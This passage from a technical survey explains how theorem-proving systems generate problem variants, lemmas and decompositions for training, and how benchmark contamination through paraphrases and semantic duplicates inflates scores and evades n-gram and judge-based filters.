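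Google's Gemini model writes most of the variants, guided by 791 examples. They include simplifications, generalizations, possible lemmas, analogous problems and steps of an imagined proof. Other programs systematically change the assumptions or the conclusion. Promising variants, such as those whose text closely resembles the original, become starting points for more variants, for up to 15 rounds. This produces hundreds of thousands of different variants for each problem. On a forum for Lean users, Rute (2024) summarized an interview in which DeepMind's Pushmeet Kohli gave simpler examples, such as proving a statement only for even numbers or for numbers below some limit.

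For the theorem about a + b = 4, a special case could require a and b to be even whole numbers. A generalization could state that if a + b = s, then ab ≤ s²/4. The subgoal h2 would be a lemma. Changing the assumption to a + b ≤ 4 makes the theorem false, since a and b could both be −10. AlphaProof can still learn from disproving this variant. Lean checks only that each variant is a well-formed statement, and the search then tries to prove or disprove it.

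AlphaProof trains on the proofs and disproofs it finds for these variants while it keeps attempting the original problem. This gives it successes to learn from when its attempts at the original all fail, as subproblems do in GRPO.

The table shows results for test-time learning and for search alone. Formal-IMO contains 258 non-geometry problems from past International Mathematical Olympiads (IMO). The PutnamBench column covers 189 problems that Hubert and colleagues kept out of training. A TPU is one of Google's AI chips.

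| Method | Average computation per problem | MiniF2F | Formal-IMO | PutnamBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 2 TPU-minutes | 96.3% | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search | 12 TPU-hours | 97.7% | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Test-time learning | 50 TPU-days | 97.5% | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Test-time learning | 500 TPU-days | 99.6% | 58.3% | 56.1% |

With 500 TPU-days per problem, test-time learning used 1,000 times as much computation as the longer search and scored about 15 points higher on Formal-IMO and 17 points higher on PutnamBench. On Formal-IMO, each tenfold increase in computation added about 4.1 points from the shorter search to the longer one, and 4.9 points from the longer search to the longest run of test-time learning. On PutnamBench, the gains were 4.5 and 5.6 points. If search had kept improving at the same rate, it would have come close to the results of test-time learning with the same computation.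 Search usually improves more slowly as it grows, so learning from variants probably has a real advantage, but this comparison doesn't show how large it is.

The results were also uneven across subjects. With test-time learning, AlphaProof solved about three-quarters of the algebra and number theory problems in Formal-IMO but only 20.3% of those in combinatorics. At the 2024 IMO, it solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem, each after two or three days of test-time learning, but neither of the two combinatorics problems.

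AlphaProof's variants range from small edits to new lemmas, so its success is not evidence that structural changes help more than rewording. Hubert and colleagues note that both the quality and the number of variants affect the results.

### Lemmas that other theorems can reuse

A lemma written for one theorem may be useless for any other. In *DreamProver*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tried to build small libraries of lemmas that apply more widely. Their system adds the lemmas to the language model's prompt without changing the model's parameters, so the results show which lemmas help a model prove theorems, but not whether training on them would help.

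DreamProver alternates between two phases. In the "wake" phase, it tries to prove a set of training theorems with its current lemma library. If a direct proof fails, it writes a sketch and turns the gaps into smaller theorems. In the "sleep" phase, it groups its collected theorems by meaning and asks a language model to propose general lemmas for each group. It discards candidates that don't resemble any theorem in the group or that duplicate an existing lemma, then tries to prove the rest in Lean. When the library is full, it drops the least-used lemmas.

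After five cycles on 100 training problems about inequalities, the library contained 41 lemmas. Zhang and colleagues then tested it on 154 other inequality problems, with OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex writing the proofs.

| Version | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Full DreamProver | 104 |
| Only one cycle | 76 |
| Only one cycle, without grouping | 53 |
| No library | 55 |
| One cycle, with a search for relevant lemmas | 61 |

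These ablations come closest to isolating the value of lemmas. A library made from individual, ungrouped subgoals was no better than no library, while the general lemmas nearly doubled the number of problems solved. The ungrouped library was also oversized, which made its useful lemmas harder to find, so its poor result reflects both how specific the lemmas were and how many the model had to read.

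The model used 35 of the 41 lemmas, and they appeared in 71 of its 104 proofs. Reuse was less common elsewhere. In number theory, only 29 of 75 lemmas appeared in a proof. Reuse was still much more frequent than in the earlier system LEGO-Prover, where a later analysis cited by Zhang and colleagues found it extremely rare.

Breaking up theorems without a library brought no clear benefit. The version with no library, which also wrote sketches and proved the gaps, solved 55 problems, while GPT-5.3-Codex solved 56 with 32 direct attempts per problem. The comparison is rough because costs may have differed, but it suggests that the quality of the lemmas matters more than splitting the theorem.

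This is a reason to generalize subgoals before adding them to training data. A model may learn less from thousands of lemmas about particular numbers than from a few dozen that apply to many theorems. Nobody has yet tested this by fine-tuning the same model on each kind separately.

### Training a model to decompose

Proving that computer programs work correctly is a different problem, because every program has its own functions and little has been written on how to prove things about them. In *Goedel-Code-Prover*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model both to break theorems about programs into lemmas and to prove the lemmas. Two general-purpose models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Flash, wrote 281,000 examples of decomposition and 151,000 examples of completing proofs, all from about 5,000 problems.

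Li and colleagues score each decomposition automatically. It gets zero unless Lean can derive the theorem from the proposed lemmas, and unless random tests fail to find a counterexample to any lemma. Otherwise, the score depends on how much simpler the lemmas are than the theorem. Let d(G) be the number of logical and program operators in the theorem G, and d(Lᵢ) the number in lemma Lᵢ. The score is

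S = max(1 − D / d(G), 0), where D = T · log Σ exp(d(Lᵢ) / T)

Here T is a smoothing parameter, and D is slightly larger than the operator count of the hardest lemma. One of their examples is a function that finds the only item in a list that appears once. The theorem has 18 operators, and its two lemmas have 7 and 8. With T = 1, D is about 8.3 and the score is 0.54. If the lemmas had 1 and 17 operators, the score would be about 0.06. The formula therefore gives a low score to a decomposition that leaves nearly all the difficulty in one lemma.

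The number of operators is a crude measure of difficulty, but it works fairly well. Given one theorem that the system solved and one that it did not, the score before rescaling identified the solved one about 90% of the time. The checks are also necessary, since Lean rejected 45% to 59% of the proposed decompositions, depending on the benchmark, because the lemmas did not yield the theorem. In 32% to 46% of runs, random tests disproved at least one lemma.

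After SFT, Li and colleagues trained the model on decomposition with GRPO, using this score as the reward. They also continued training it on successful proofs to preserve its ability to complete lemmas. They then replaced parts of the system to see which ones mattered. The table gives results on Verina, a set of 189 programs to verify.

| Model that decomposes | Model that completes the proofs | Programs verified |
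|---|---|---|
| None | Gemini-3-Flash | 19.6% |
| GPT-5.2-Pro | Gemini-3-Flash | 54.4% |
| Trained 8B model | Gemini-3-Flash | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.2-Pro | Trained 8B model | 59.2% |
| Trained 8B model | Trained 8B model | 68.8% |

Adding a decomposition stage made the largest difference, even when no model had special training for it. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model without such training, rose from 20.1% to 44.9% when it could work through lemmas. Some of this gain comes from extra computation, because the staged method makes many more attempts than a model writing whole proofs.

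Using the trained model instead of GPT-5.2-Pro for decomposition added 3.8 points (about seven programs) when Gemini completed the proofs and 9.6 points when the trained model completed them. Because the trained model is much smaller than GPT-5.2-Pro, these gains suggest that the decomposition examples were useful, but they don't show that the examples were more useful than other data. Testing this would require training the same model on 281,000 additional completed proofs instead.

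Most of the benefit was already present after SFT. With up to 32 runs per program, the model verified 66.1% before reinforcement learning and 68.8% afterwards. That is a difference of about five programs, measured on a single training run. Across three benchmarks, the full system verified 62.0% of 427 programs, compared with 23.8% for the best competing system, but Li and colleagues did not give the competing systems equal computation.

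### Decomposition within a larger training set

A much larger experiment gives a less favourable result for decomposition. In *daVinci-Prover*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) built a 33.7-billion-token dataset for training between general pretraining and SFT. About 4.7 million decomposition examples make up a quarter of it. For each example, a stronger model received a theorem with a verified proof and wrote a plan, lemmas with their dependencies, and a complete proof assembled from those lemmas.

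The rest includes examples of trying alternative steps, repairing failed proofs and judging informal arguments. It also includes records of agents, which are models that work on a proof over many turns by editing files, looking up theorems and reading Lean's output. Every model then received SFT on about 36,000 successful agent records.

Training the older Qwen3-8B on the whole dataset raised its average accuracy on three tests by 13.7 points over SFT alone. The newer Qwen3.5-9B gained only 1.3 points over SFT alone on MiniF2F and 2.6 on PutnamBench, with eight attempts per problem. The newer model may already have learned much of what the dataset teaches.

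Zhu and colleagues also trained Qwen3.5-9B on two parts of the data separately. FATE-M contains textbook exercises in abstract algebra, and ProofNet contains undergraduate theorems.

| Added training before SFT | Tokens | MiniF2F | FATE-M | ProofNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 87.4% | 88.4% | 42.9% |
| Decomposition, search, repair and judging | 25.3 billion | 87.8% | 89.8% | 43.6% |
| Agent records | 8.4 billion | 88.8% | 92.2% | 43.5% |

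The part with decomposition examples improved accuracy by 0.4 to 1.4 points. The agent records did better on two of the three tests with a third as many tokens, probably because they closely resemble the test tasks. Zhu and colleagues report that combining the two parts worked better than either alone.

Decomposition accounts for only about two-fifths of the newly written material in its part. Even this small gain may not be due to decomposition, but the other kinds of data could also have diluted a larger effect. The result still suggests that training a capable modern model on billions of tokens of decompositions doesn't guarantee a large improvement.

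The training did change how the models wrote proofs. On PutnamBench problems that the stronger model had failed in all eight attempts, the average number of intermediate statements in Qwen3.5-9B's first full proof rose from 5.1 to 9.6. The average hardly changed on easy problems. However, the stronger model used fewer intermediate statements for a given length of proof and solved more problems, so a more finely divided proof isn't necessarily better.

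A change to the software around the model had a much larger effect than the decomposition data. When a long attempt filled the model's context, the software replaced older steps with a short record of the results and let the model continue. With no further training, the 35-billion-parameter version's pass@1 rose from 90.1% to 97.1% on MiniF2F and from 16.3% to 42.0% on FATE-H, a harder set of algebra problems. If this software had been introduced together with new lemmas, it would have been easy to credit the lemmas with the improvement.

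### Benchmark scores from 2025 and 2026

Scores on the main benchmarks rose quickly while these methods spread.

| System | Date | MiniF2F | PutnamBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2, 671B | April 2025 | 88.9% (8,192 attempts) | 49 of 658 (1,024 attempts) |
| Goedel-Prover-V2, 32B, with corrections | August 2025 | 92.6% (1,024 attempts) | 86 of 644 (184 attempts) |
| AlphaProof, with test-time learning | November 2025 | 99.6% (corrected version) | 56.1% of 189 |
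| daVinci-Prover, 35B | 2026 | 94.3% (8 attempts) | 26.5% of 672 (8 attempts) |

MiniF2F has little room left for improvement. PutnamBench still distinguishes between systems, but these scores are not the highest reported on it. Lin and colleagues note that the closed system Seed-Prover had solved 331 PutnamBench problems in 2025. In the daVinci-Prover tests, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the general-purpose model that had supplied the training examples, solved 39.7% with the same software and number of attempts, more than the specialized models trained on those examples.

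The systems in the table differ in model size, training data, search method and computation, so their scores don't show how much of the progress came from lemmas and subgoals. The scores do show that developers can use both in very strong provers. The systems also differ in what counts as an attempt, which is a single written proof for DeepSeek-Prover-V2 but can include up to 30 rounds of editing and checking for daVinci-Prover.

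Even the test questions differ between evaluations. Lin and colleagues found that MiniF2F's version of one 1981 IMO problem requires only a proof of a general recurrence, an intermediate step towards the number that contestants had to find. Groups have corrected different errors in the benchmark and run different versions of Lean. The 8-billion-parameter Goedel-Prover-V2 scored 84.6% on MiniF2F in its developers' tests, but the daVinci-Prover paper lists it at 79.4%, also with 32 attempts. That 5.2-point difference is several times the gain from the part of the daVinci-Prover data that contained decompositions.

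## Contamination when added data resembles the test

People use benchmark scores to judge how well a model solves problems it has not seen. Contamination, the presence of test content in the training data, can make those scores too high. Augmentation makes contamination harder to notice because it produces examples that share content with an existing problem but not its wording. If the existing problem matches a test item, every example made from it can add test content to the training data.

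### What each kind of example carries over

Suppose the question about James's beef is a test item, and a copy is accidentally included in the problem set a developer wants to enlarge. A paraphrase keeps the whole question and its answer, $110. A resampled solution adds another demonstration of the method. A version with new numbers changes the answer but keeps the method.

A subproblem may keep only one step of the original problem. In James's case, that step is an ordinary multiplication found in many other problems, so it reveals almost nothing about the original. In a harder problem, such as the one about a ball bouncing inside a triangle, a single step can contain much of the difficulty. A training question that asks only for the formula for the number of bounces could give a model a large advantage on the full problem, even without mentioning its numbers or answer.

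Test content can also come from the model that writes the new examples. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) examined four public base models, which have had general pretraining but no training as assistants. Each model received a few solved examples and a test question, and could keep writing after its answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base went on to write out other test items with their reference answers, reproducing 80.1% of the GSM8K test and 96.3% of HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. Researchers often generate new training questions similarly, by showing a model some examples and asking for more. Such a model could unintentionally put test items into a training set, although the study did not test this.

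In 2023, Shuo Yang and colleagues fine-tuned models on rephrased test items and found that scores on those items rose, while filters that look for matching text missed the overlap. The study left open how common such items are in real training data, and whether training on them also raises scores on other items in the same benchmark.

### Semantic duplicates in the data of Olmo 3

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) studied both questions in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*. They call a training item a semantic duplicate of a test item if the wording differs but learning to solve the training item is enough to solve the test item. Soft contamination is the presence of such duplicates in the training data.

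They searched the data of Olmo 3, whose developers have published what they trained it on. The search had four steps:

1. A model turned about 260 gigabytes of text into vectors. The text included all the data from the later stages of training and a 1% sample of the pretraining data.
2. For each test item, a program found the training texts with the most similar vectors.
3. Google's Gemini 3 Flash judged up to 100 of these matches from each of five datasets.
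4. The larger Gemini 3 Pro checked the pairs that the first judge had accepted.

A search of part of the pretraining data found at least one duplicate for 75.9% of 468 problems from Codeforces, a competitive programming site, and for every task in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises. These shares depend on how many matches are checked for each problem. The single closest match was a duplicate for only 28.4% of the Codeforces problems. The full pretraining data probably contain duplicates of more problems.

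The MBPP result is less surprising given that the tasks include picking the even numbers out of a list and computing the volume of a sphere, which any large collection of code will contain. One match for the sphere task is a C-style function that computes 4/3 with integer division, gets 1 and so returns the wrong volume. It still counts as a duplicate because the judge compares only the tasks, not the solutions.

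Spiesberger and colleagues also sorted 2,350 of the duplicate pairs by form.

| Form of duplicate | Codeforces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Same algorithm, different problem | 63.2% | 42.9% |
| Training problem is a more general version | 8.0% | 22.6% |
| Paraphrase in the same language | 9.9% | 19.3% |
| Nearly word for word | 15.3% | 2.2% |
| Translation into another human or programming language | 1.9% | 8.9% |
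| Opposite question with the same logic | 1.6% | 4.1% |

Most of the duplicates are not paraphrases. One MBPP task is to find the greatest difference between the number of 0s and the number of 1s in any stretch of a binary string. Its match in the training data is to find the largest sum of any stretch of a list of numbers. If each 0 counts as +1 and each 1 as −1, the test task becomes the training task. The training example supplies the algorithm, but the model still has to find the conversion.

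It is debatable whether such a pair should count as contamination, since a student who learns an algorithm and recognizes where it applies has learned something useful. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) treats the difference between reasoning and pattern completion as partly a matter of quantity. A model that has seen three questions in the style of GSM8K may need real multi-step reasoning to solve a fourth, but after 10,000 it may only need to complete a familiar pattern. A correct answer is then weaker evidence that the model could handle an unfamiliar problem.

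### Training on duplicates of half a benchmark

Spiesberger and colleagues measured the effect on scores by splitting each of three benchmarks in half. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct on copies or duplicates of one half, with solutions written by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. They then tested it on the original items of both halves and, as a control, on a related benchmark. They call the result shallow generalization if accuracy rises on the half not used in fine-tuning but not on the control.

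MuSR consists of murder mysteries that a program builds from trees of facts. Each duplicate is a new story based on the same tree, sometimes with changes to details that do not affect the answer. The simplest duplicates of ZebraLogic's logic puzzles are paraphrases. The MBPP duplicates have alternative Python solutions.

| Benchmark and training data | Half used for training | Other half | Control |
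|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR: no fine-tuning | – | 66.0% | 28.3% |
| MuSR: exact copies | 87.9% | 87.3% | 27.7% |
| MuSR: new stories from the same trees | 85.8% | 86.2% | 29.3% |
| MuSR: most similar non-duplicates | – | 68.6% | 25.1% |
| ZebraLogic: no fine-tuning | – | 36.9% | 50.1% |
| ZebraLogic: exact copies | 48.4% | 43.4% | 49.5% |
| ZebraLogic: paraphrases | 39.2% | 36.2% | 49.3% |
| ZebraLogic: most similar non-duplicates | – | 22.9% | – |
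| MBPP: no fine-tuning | – | 46.4% | 55.3% |
| MBPP: exact copies | 63.0% | 48.8% | 49.2% |
| MBPP: alternative solutions | 55.1% | 53.6% | 67.0% |
| MBPP: most similar non-duplicates | – | 48.8% | 53.1% |

Training on duplicates of one half of MuSR raised accuracy by about 20 points on both halves. The training set had no duplicates of the other half, so the model must have improved there by practicing on the same kind of mystery. It also learned from solutions written by a model that scores 91.6% on MuSR. When the weaker GPT-4.1 mini wrote the solutions, accuracy was about 4 points lower. The study doesn't report training on entirely new mysteries generated by the same program, which might have helped just as much.

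Similar items that were not duplicates brought no clear gain on any benchmark. Spiesberger and colleagues conclude that a shared topic is not enough to improve performance. But the texts closest to MuSR in the Olmo data had a similarity of only about 0.4 out of 1, and a manual check found nothing like a MuSR problem among them. Training on the similar items also lowered ZebraLogic accuracy by 14 points, so the fine-tuning itself could reduce performance. The comparison rules out a benefit from loosely related text, but it provides little evidence about text that closely resembles test items, such as their subproblems.

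The controls are also weak. The control for MuSR is a set of detective puzzles on which Olmo 3 scored 28%, where guessing gives about 24%, so the model had little ability for training to improve. The control for ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, tests school science. Only MBPP had a control that closely resembled it, HumanEval, and accuracy there rose by 11.7 points, more than on the other half of MBPP. That gain looks more like useful augmentation than shallow generalization.

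At least 49.5% of ZebraLogic's test items appeared word for word in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data, so many items in the "unseen" half were not new to the model. The Olmo team has since corrected the error.

### Duplicates at a realistic rate

A training set made entirely of duplicates is unrealistic, so Spiesberger and colleagues estimated how common duplicates are. For MBPP, about 40% of the training texts in the 0.1% closest to a test item were duplicates. That works out to about 4 duplicates of a given test item in every 10,000 training examples.

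They then fine-tuned three base models on 10,000 ordinary examples from the Olmo data. In a second version of this training set, they replaced 500 examples with four duplicates of each of 125 MuSR mysteries. In a third, they used four exact copies of each mystery instead. The table shows accuracy on the other 125 mysteries after ten passes through the data.

| Model | No duplicates | Semantic duplicates | Exact copies |
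|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | 51.0% | 62.4% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 59.0% | 68.9% | 65.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 63.3% | 74.7% | 75.0% |

Training on semantic duplicates raised scores by 9.9 to 11.4 points on mysteries that had no duplicates in the training data. The two Qwen models showed a clear gain by the fifth pass. Olmo showed none by then, and about half of the gap that appeared later arose because the model trained without duplicates got worse.

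The rate is realistic only in a narrow sense. It comes from easy programming tasks, and the Olmo data contained no natural duplicates of MuSR. Spiesberger and colleagues consider the estimate conservative. But if all 257 tasks in the MBPP test set had duplicates at this rate, the duplicates would make up about a tenth of the training data, unless single examples matched several tasks. In the experiment, one benchmark took up 5% of the training set, which is a large share for a general-purpose model's training data but not for a specialized set of reasoning problems.

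### Whether subproblems and lemmas can leak a test

The written definition in *Soft Contamination* is broad enough to include lemmas, because it covers training items that supply the insight for a test problem. The second judge was similarly instructed to decide whether the training problem provides significant insight needed for a major part of the test problem. The first judge used narrower categories, which would work roughly as follows if James's question were the test item.

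| Training question | Relation to the test item | Counted as a duplicate |
|---|---|---|
| The same question, reworded | equivalent | yes |
| James's bill, and then his change from $200 | contains the test item | yes |
| The weight of James's packs | part of the test item | no |
| A different problem that needs the same insight | related | no |

The second judge saw only the pairs that the first had accepted. The first judge would therefore have removed most subproblems and lemmas of test items before the second assessed their insight, so the reported shares largely exclude them.

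Spiesberger and colleagues checked the first judge against their own labels for 190 pairs. The judge accepted at least 96% of the equivalent and nearly identical pairs. It missed 30.4% of the Codeforces pairs and 16.5% of the MBPP pairs in which the training problem contained the test problem as a part or special case. The Codeforces figure comes from 23 pairs, each judged ten times, so it is a rough estimate.

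Splitting a training problem into subproblems can reproduce a test question if the problem contains one. Suppose the training set includes the question about James's bill and his change from $200, and the filter lets it through as a different problem. If a developer then splits it, the first subproblem is the test question on its own. Filtering the data again after decomposition would be safer. This is an inference from how the methods work, and none of these studies measures how often it happens.

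None of them trains a model on lemmas taken from test items and measures the effect on the full items, either. Two earlier results suggest different answers. Intermediate questions in the prompt helped in *What Outcome RL Buys*, so a model that had memorized such a question in training might also benefit, though less reliably. But in the study of unlearnable problems, training on separate subproblems barely helped a small model solve the originals, so such subproblems may leak less than their content suggests, at least to models of that size.

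Song, An and colleagues (2026), in *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education*, argue that fragments of solutions and partial clues can point a model to a test answer even when no single fragment reveals it. They had language models delete parts of 100 multiple-choice questions, rewrite them and add noise, and then combined several damaged versions into one prompt. Several models did better with these prompts than with a faithful copy of the question, which Song and colleagues attribute to remembered test content. A simpler possibility is that the rewriting models, which had seen the full question, added useful reasoning, and several rewrites give more chances for this than one. Because the audit involved no training, it cannot show that fragments in the training data caused the effect.

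Specific lemmas should leak much more about test problems than general ones. The fact that squares are never negative helps with thousands of inequalities, so a prover that learns it has learned general mathematics. The formula for bounces in a triangle helps with very few problems besides the one it came from. Generalizing lemmas before training on them, as DreamProver does for its library, would therefore probably reduce the leak.

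### Two benchmarks with a validation half

Some overlap between training data and benchmarks is deliberate and openly reported. Many benchmarks have a validation set, which developers may use while building a system, and a test set for the final measurement. Ren and colleagues used validation problems from two such benchmarks to train DeepSeek-Prover-V2.

For the first, MiniF2F, Ren and colleagues added subgoals of hard validation problems to the prover's training problems and kept the test half for evaluation. The second, ProofNet, has 185 validation problems and 186 test problems. Ren and colleagues fine-tuned on a public synthetic dataset by Kefan Dong and Tengyu Ma that included variants of the ProofNet validation problems, so they reported results only on the test half.

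Both uses are legitimate by the usual conventions of machine learning, because the prover was not trained on the test problems. But the two halves of MiniF2F are very similar. Each has 20 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, 15 from AIME, 45 from another American competition, 130 from the MATH dataset and 34 written for the benchmark. Practising on one half therefore exposes a prover to the same mix of topics, difficulty and formal style as the other half.

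Chai, Yu and Sakuma (2026), in *When Benchmarks Leak*, class this arrangement as the mildest of three levels of contamination. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B on general instructions mixed with some benchmark items, each included three times. TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions, and MMLU covers academic and professional knowledge. The table compares a model trained without benchmark items to one trained with them.

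| Relation of test items to the leaked items | TruthfulQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Identical | 28.7%, then 97.6% | 45.1%, then 89.2% |
| Same meaning, different wording | 24.9%, then 97.1% | 43.4%, then 87.5% |
| Different items from the same benchmark | 26.9%, then 86.1% | 40.6%, then 47.5% |

Rewording gave almost no protection. Training on different items from the same benchmark added 59 points on TruthfulQA but only 7 on MMLU. TruthfulQA questions are mostly variations on one theme, so a model can probably learn what kind of answer scores well. MMLU covers many unrelated facts, so knowing some helps little with the others.

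Nobody has measured where MiniF2F falls between these two. Together, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and the system used during its training solved 91% of the validation problems, and the finished model solved 89% of the test problems. This small gap doesn't show whether practice on the validation half inflated the test score, because a large benefit to both halves would also leave a small gap. MuSR scores, for example, rose by the same amount on both halves. To find out, the team would have to train the same prover without the validation problems.

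The test score still measures how well the prover handles new problems of a kind it has practised. It is weaker evidence about unfamiliar kinds of theorem, and comparisons with a prover that has never trained on the validation half are unfair to that prover. AlphaProof is a different case because its stated method includes making variants of the target problem at test time, without a given solution.

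Validation data can affect a score even when no model trains on them. *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (2026) notes that NVIDIA used LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, both as validation data for reinforcement learning and to report results for its Nemotron models. If developers keep the model version that scores best on a benchmark, they fit their choices to that benchmark.

### Filters and how much they catch

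Most developers remove test items by searching for shared strings of words. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a typical filter, which looks for any run of eight units of text (an 8-gram) that a training document shares with an item from 208 benchmarks. The highest match rate in any of its data was 0.026% of documents. The developers point out that the filter will not find paraphrased or translated items. If units are counted as words, the original and reworded versions of James's question share no run longer than the three words "packs of beef", so this filter would miss the paraphrase.

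Spiesberger and colleagues applied the filters from several well-known models to the duplicate pairs they had found. The table shows the share of pairs that each filter removed.

| Filter | Codeforces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4: shared string of 50 characters | 6.5% | 0.3% |
| GPT-3: shared 13-gram | 6.1% | 0.1% |
| Olmo 3: full procedure | 5.8% | 0.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5: full procedure | 0.8% | less than 0.1% |
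| All methods tested, combined | 10.9% | 0.6% |

These filters may do somewhat better on raw data. The Olmo team had already filtered the collection that the pairs came from, which probably removed some of the easiest duplicates to find. Still, the table shows that another filter of the same kind misses nearly all the remaining duplicates.

Newer procedures also compare meaning. *IronLLM* (2026) uses vectors to find similar fine-tuning examples, then has a language model and people check them. It counts an example as contaminated only if both its meaning and what it tests match the benchmark item. It does not count related examples that were written independently, which would probably include most lemmas.

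In October 2026, NVIDIA published one of the most detailed evaluations of such a procedure in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026). The procedure has four stages:

1. It reduces each training example to its problem statement and removes standard phrases that recur throughout the dataset.
2. It compares the statement with every question in 30 benchmarks, both by shared strings and by similarity of meaning, and makes a short list of candidates.
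3. Claude Opus 4.6 classifies each candidate pair and rates from 0 to 4 how unfair an advantage the example would give.
4. The program removes examples that the judge calls contaminated with a rating of at least 3.

The developers tested the procedure on questions from Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks for agents, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. They altered these questions in 13 ways and mixed them with unaltered questions from other benchmarks. The judge caught 87.5% of the altered Terminal-Bench tasks and 79.1% of the altered GPQA questions, and wrongly flagged one of 12,763 unrelated questions. On Terminal-Bench, searching for shared strings alone caught 26.3%. The full set of checks caught some types of change much more often than others.

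| Change to the test question | Terminal-Bench | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Paraphrase | 97.2% | 93.2% |
| Translation | 94.7% | 79.4% |
| More abstract version of the problem | 73.6% | 65.0% |
| Random words deleted | 67.1% | 55.3% |

A developer who can pay for a strong judge can therefore largely solve the problem of paraphrases. Decomposition was not among the 13 changes. The closest may be the abstract versions, which keep a problem's idea but drop its details, and the procedure missed more than a quarter of those. Most duplicates in the Olmo data were of this harder kind, with the same algorithm behind a different problem, so the high scores on artificial changes may not carry over to natural ones.

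The judge's instructions cover the case where a test question is a subproblem or key step of a training problem, but they do not mention the reverse, where a training problem is a step of a test question. The procedure also examines only the problem statement, so it would miss a decisive lemma inside a worked solution or a resampled solution attached to a harmless-looking question.

In the real training data, the procedure removed 20,671 examples, or about 0.09%. The removed examples matched 6.0% of the benchmark questions, including a quarter of the problems in MATH-500, a subset of the MATH test. Some were Chinese translations that asked for a quantity derived from the original answer, such as the sum of a fraction's numerator and denominator. Others were problems whose solutions included the answer to a test question as an intermediate step. Splitting one of those into subproblems could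 have added the test question itself to the training data.

The short list is needed for accuracy as well as to limit computation. Spiesberger and colleagues trained a small classifier that found 89.3% of MBPP duplicates and wrongly flagged 0.7% of other pairs. With the same error rates on 10,000 random training examples that include 4 duplicates, it would find 3 or 4 of the duplicates and wrongly flag about 71 other examples. On a list of close matches in which 40% are duplicates, about 99% of the examples it flagged would be duplicates. But any example left off the list stays in the training data, and a lemma could be left off because it may have little in common with the theorem it helps to prove.

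### Detecting contamination in a finished model

Outsiders usually cannot search the training data, so they look for signs of contamination in the model itself. Many detection methods assume that a model is more confident about items it has trained on than about similar new ones. A systematic review of 55 studies, cited in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), concluded that no existing method is consistently reliable across types of contamination and stages of training.

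Contamination is especially hard to detect in reasoning models. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, trained models on half of each benchmark's questions and applied ten detection methods. Some methods worked reasonably well after SFT on the test questions and their step-by-step solutions. Further training with GRPO made the contamination harder to detect, even though the scores stayed inflated. When developers instead add contaminated solutions in a last round of SFT on a model that already reasons well, most methods do little better than guessing.

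Part of the reason is that the contaminated model also becomes more confident about unseen questions from the same benchmark. Consistent with this, after ten passes over exact copies of MuSR mysteries, the two Qwen models scored 99% or more on the copied mysteries, about 25 to 34 points above their accuracy on the others. With semantic duplicates, the difference was only 3 to 5 points. Rewordings in the training data therefore leave a much smaller gap between seen and unseen items for a method to detect.

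Recitation is stronger evidence of contamination when it occurs. The tests in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* count an item only if the model writes out the whole question and its reference answer, ignoring spacing and capitalization. A chance match is very unlikely for a long question, but the tests could easily miss a model trained on paraphrases or lemmas. The study also recalculates scores with every recited item marked wrong, which lowers ERNIE's GSM8K score from 91.2% to 17.2%. This correction is deliberately harsh, since the model might have solved many of those problems anyway.

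Another sign of contamination is output containing details that the model could not have worked out. In the same study, Kimi-K3.1-Pro, a model trained to work as an agent, was prompted to list its instructions for 66 command-line tasks. For 34 of them, it listed requirements that appeared only in the hidden tests, compared with 6 for the previous version of the model. In one music task, it gave the exact vocal ranges that the tests check, although the instructions mention none. This approach is hard to apply to mathematics because it depends on arbitrary details, which mathematical problems rarely have, and a correct lemma looks the same whether a model derived it or remembered it.

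## Tests and comparisons that separate structure from familiarity

A model trained on augmented data may score higher because it has learned steps it can reuse, or because it has become familiar with the benchmark. Filters and detection methods often don't show which, so researchers also need tests on which the two kinds of learning give different results. They can change the questions, hold out some combinations of steps, or score the steps separately from the whole problem. Each test favors one kind of augmentation, so a comparison needs more than one.

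### Changing the wording, numbers or conditions

Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues published an early test of this kind, GSM-Symbolic, in 2024. They wrote templates for 100 GSM8K problems to vary the names and numbers. Models' accuracy fell when they changed the numbers or added an irrelevant clause to a problem.

More recent models solve grade-school problems just as well when the numbers are changed, but they solve well-known competition problems less well after the same change. Cheng and colleagues used VeRA to generate new versions of problems from four benchmarks, keeping the computation the same, and tested 16 models. Beyond-AIME's problems are at least as hard as AIME's but have circulated much less.

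| Benchmark | Original problems | New versions | Models that scored lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 94.9% | 95.2% | 1 of 16 |
| Beyond-AIME | 58.3% | 57.3% | 10 of 16 |
| AIME 2025 | 79.2% | 72.1% | 16 of 16 |
| AIME 2024 | 84.5% | 70.3% | 16 of 16 |

Accuracy clearly fell only on problems that were both hard and widely circulated, and it fell twice as far for the older contest. Familiarity explains this pattern well. Changing the numbers may also have made the problems harder, because contest writers choose numbers that work out neatly. One model reused a division into cases that stopped at four, although the new numbers made that division invalid. The stable scores on Beyond-AIME count against the idea that new numbers made the problems harder, but each AIME year has only 30 problems. The reported 95% interval for the 2024 drop, 11.4 to 17.0 points, reflects variation between models,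 not between problems.

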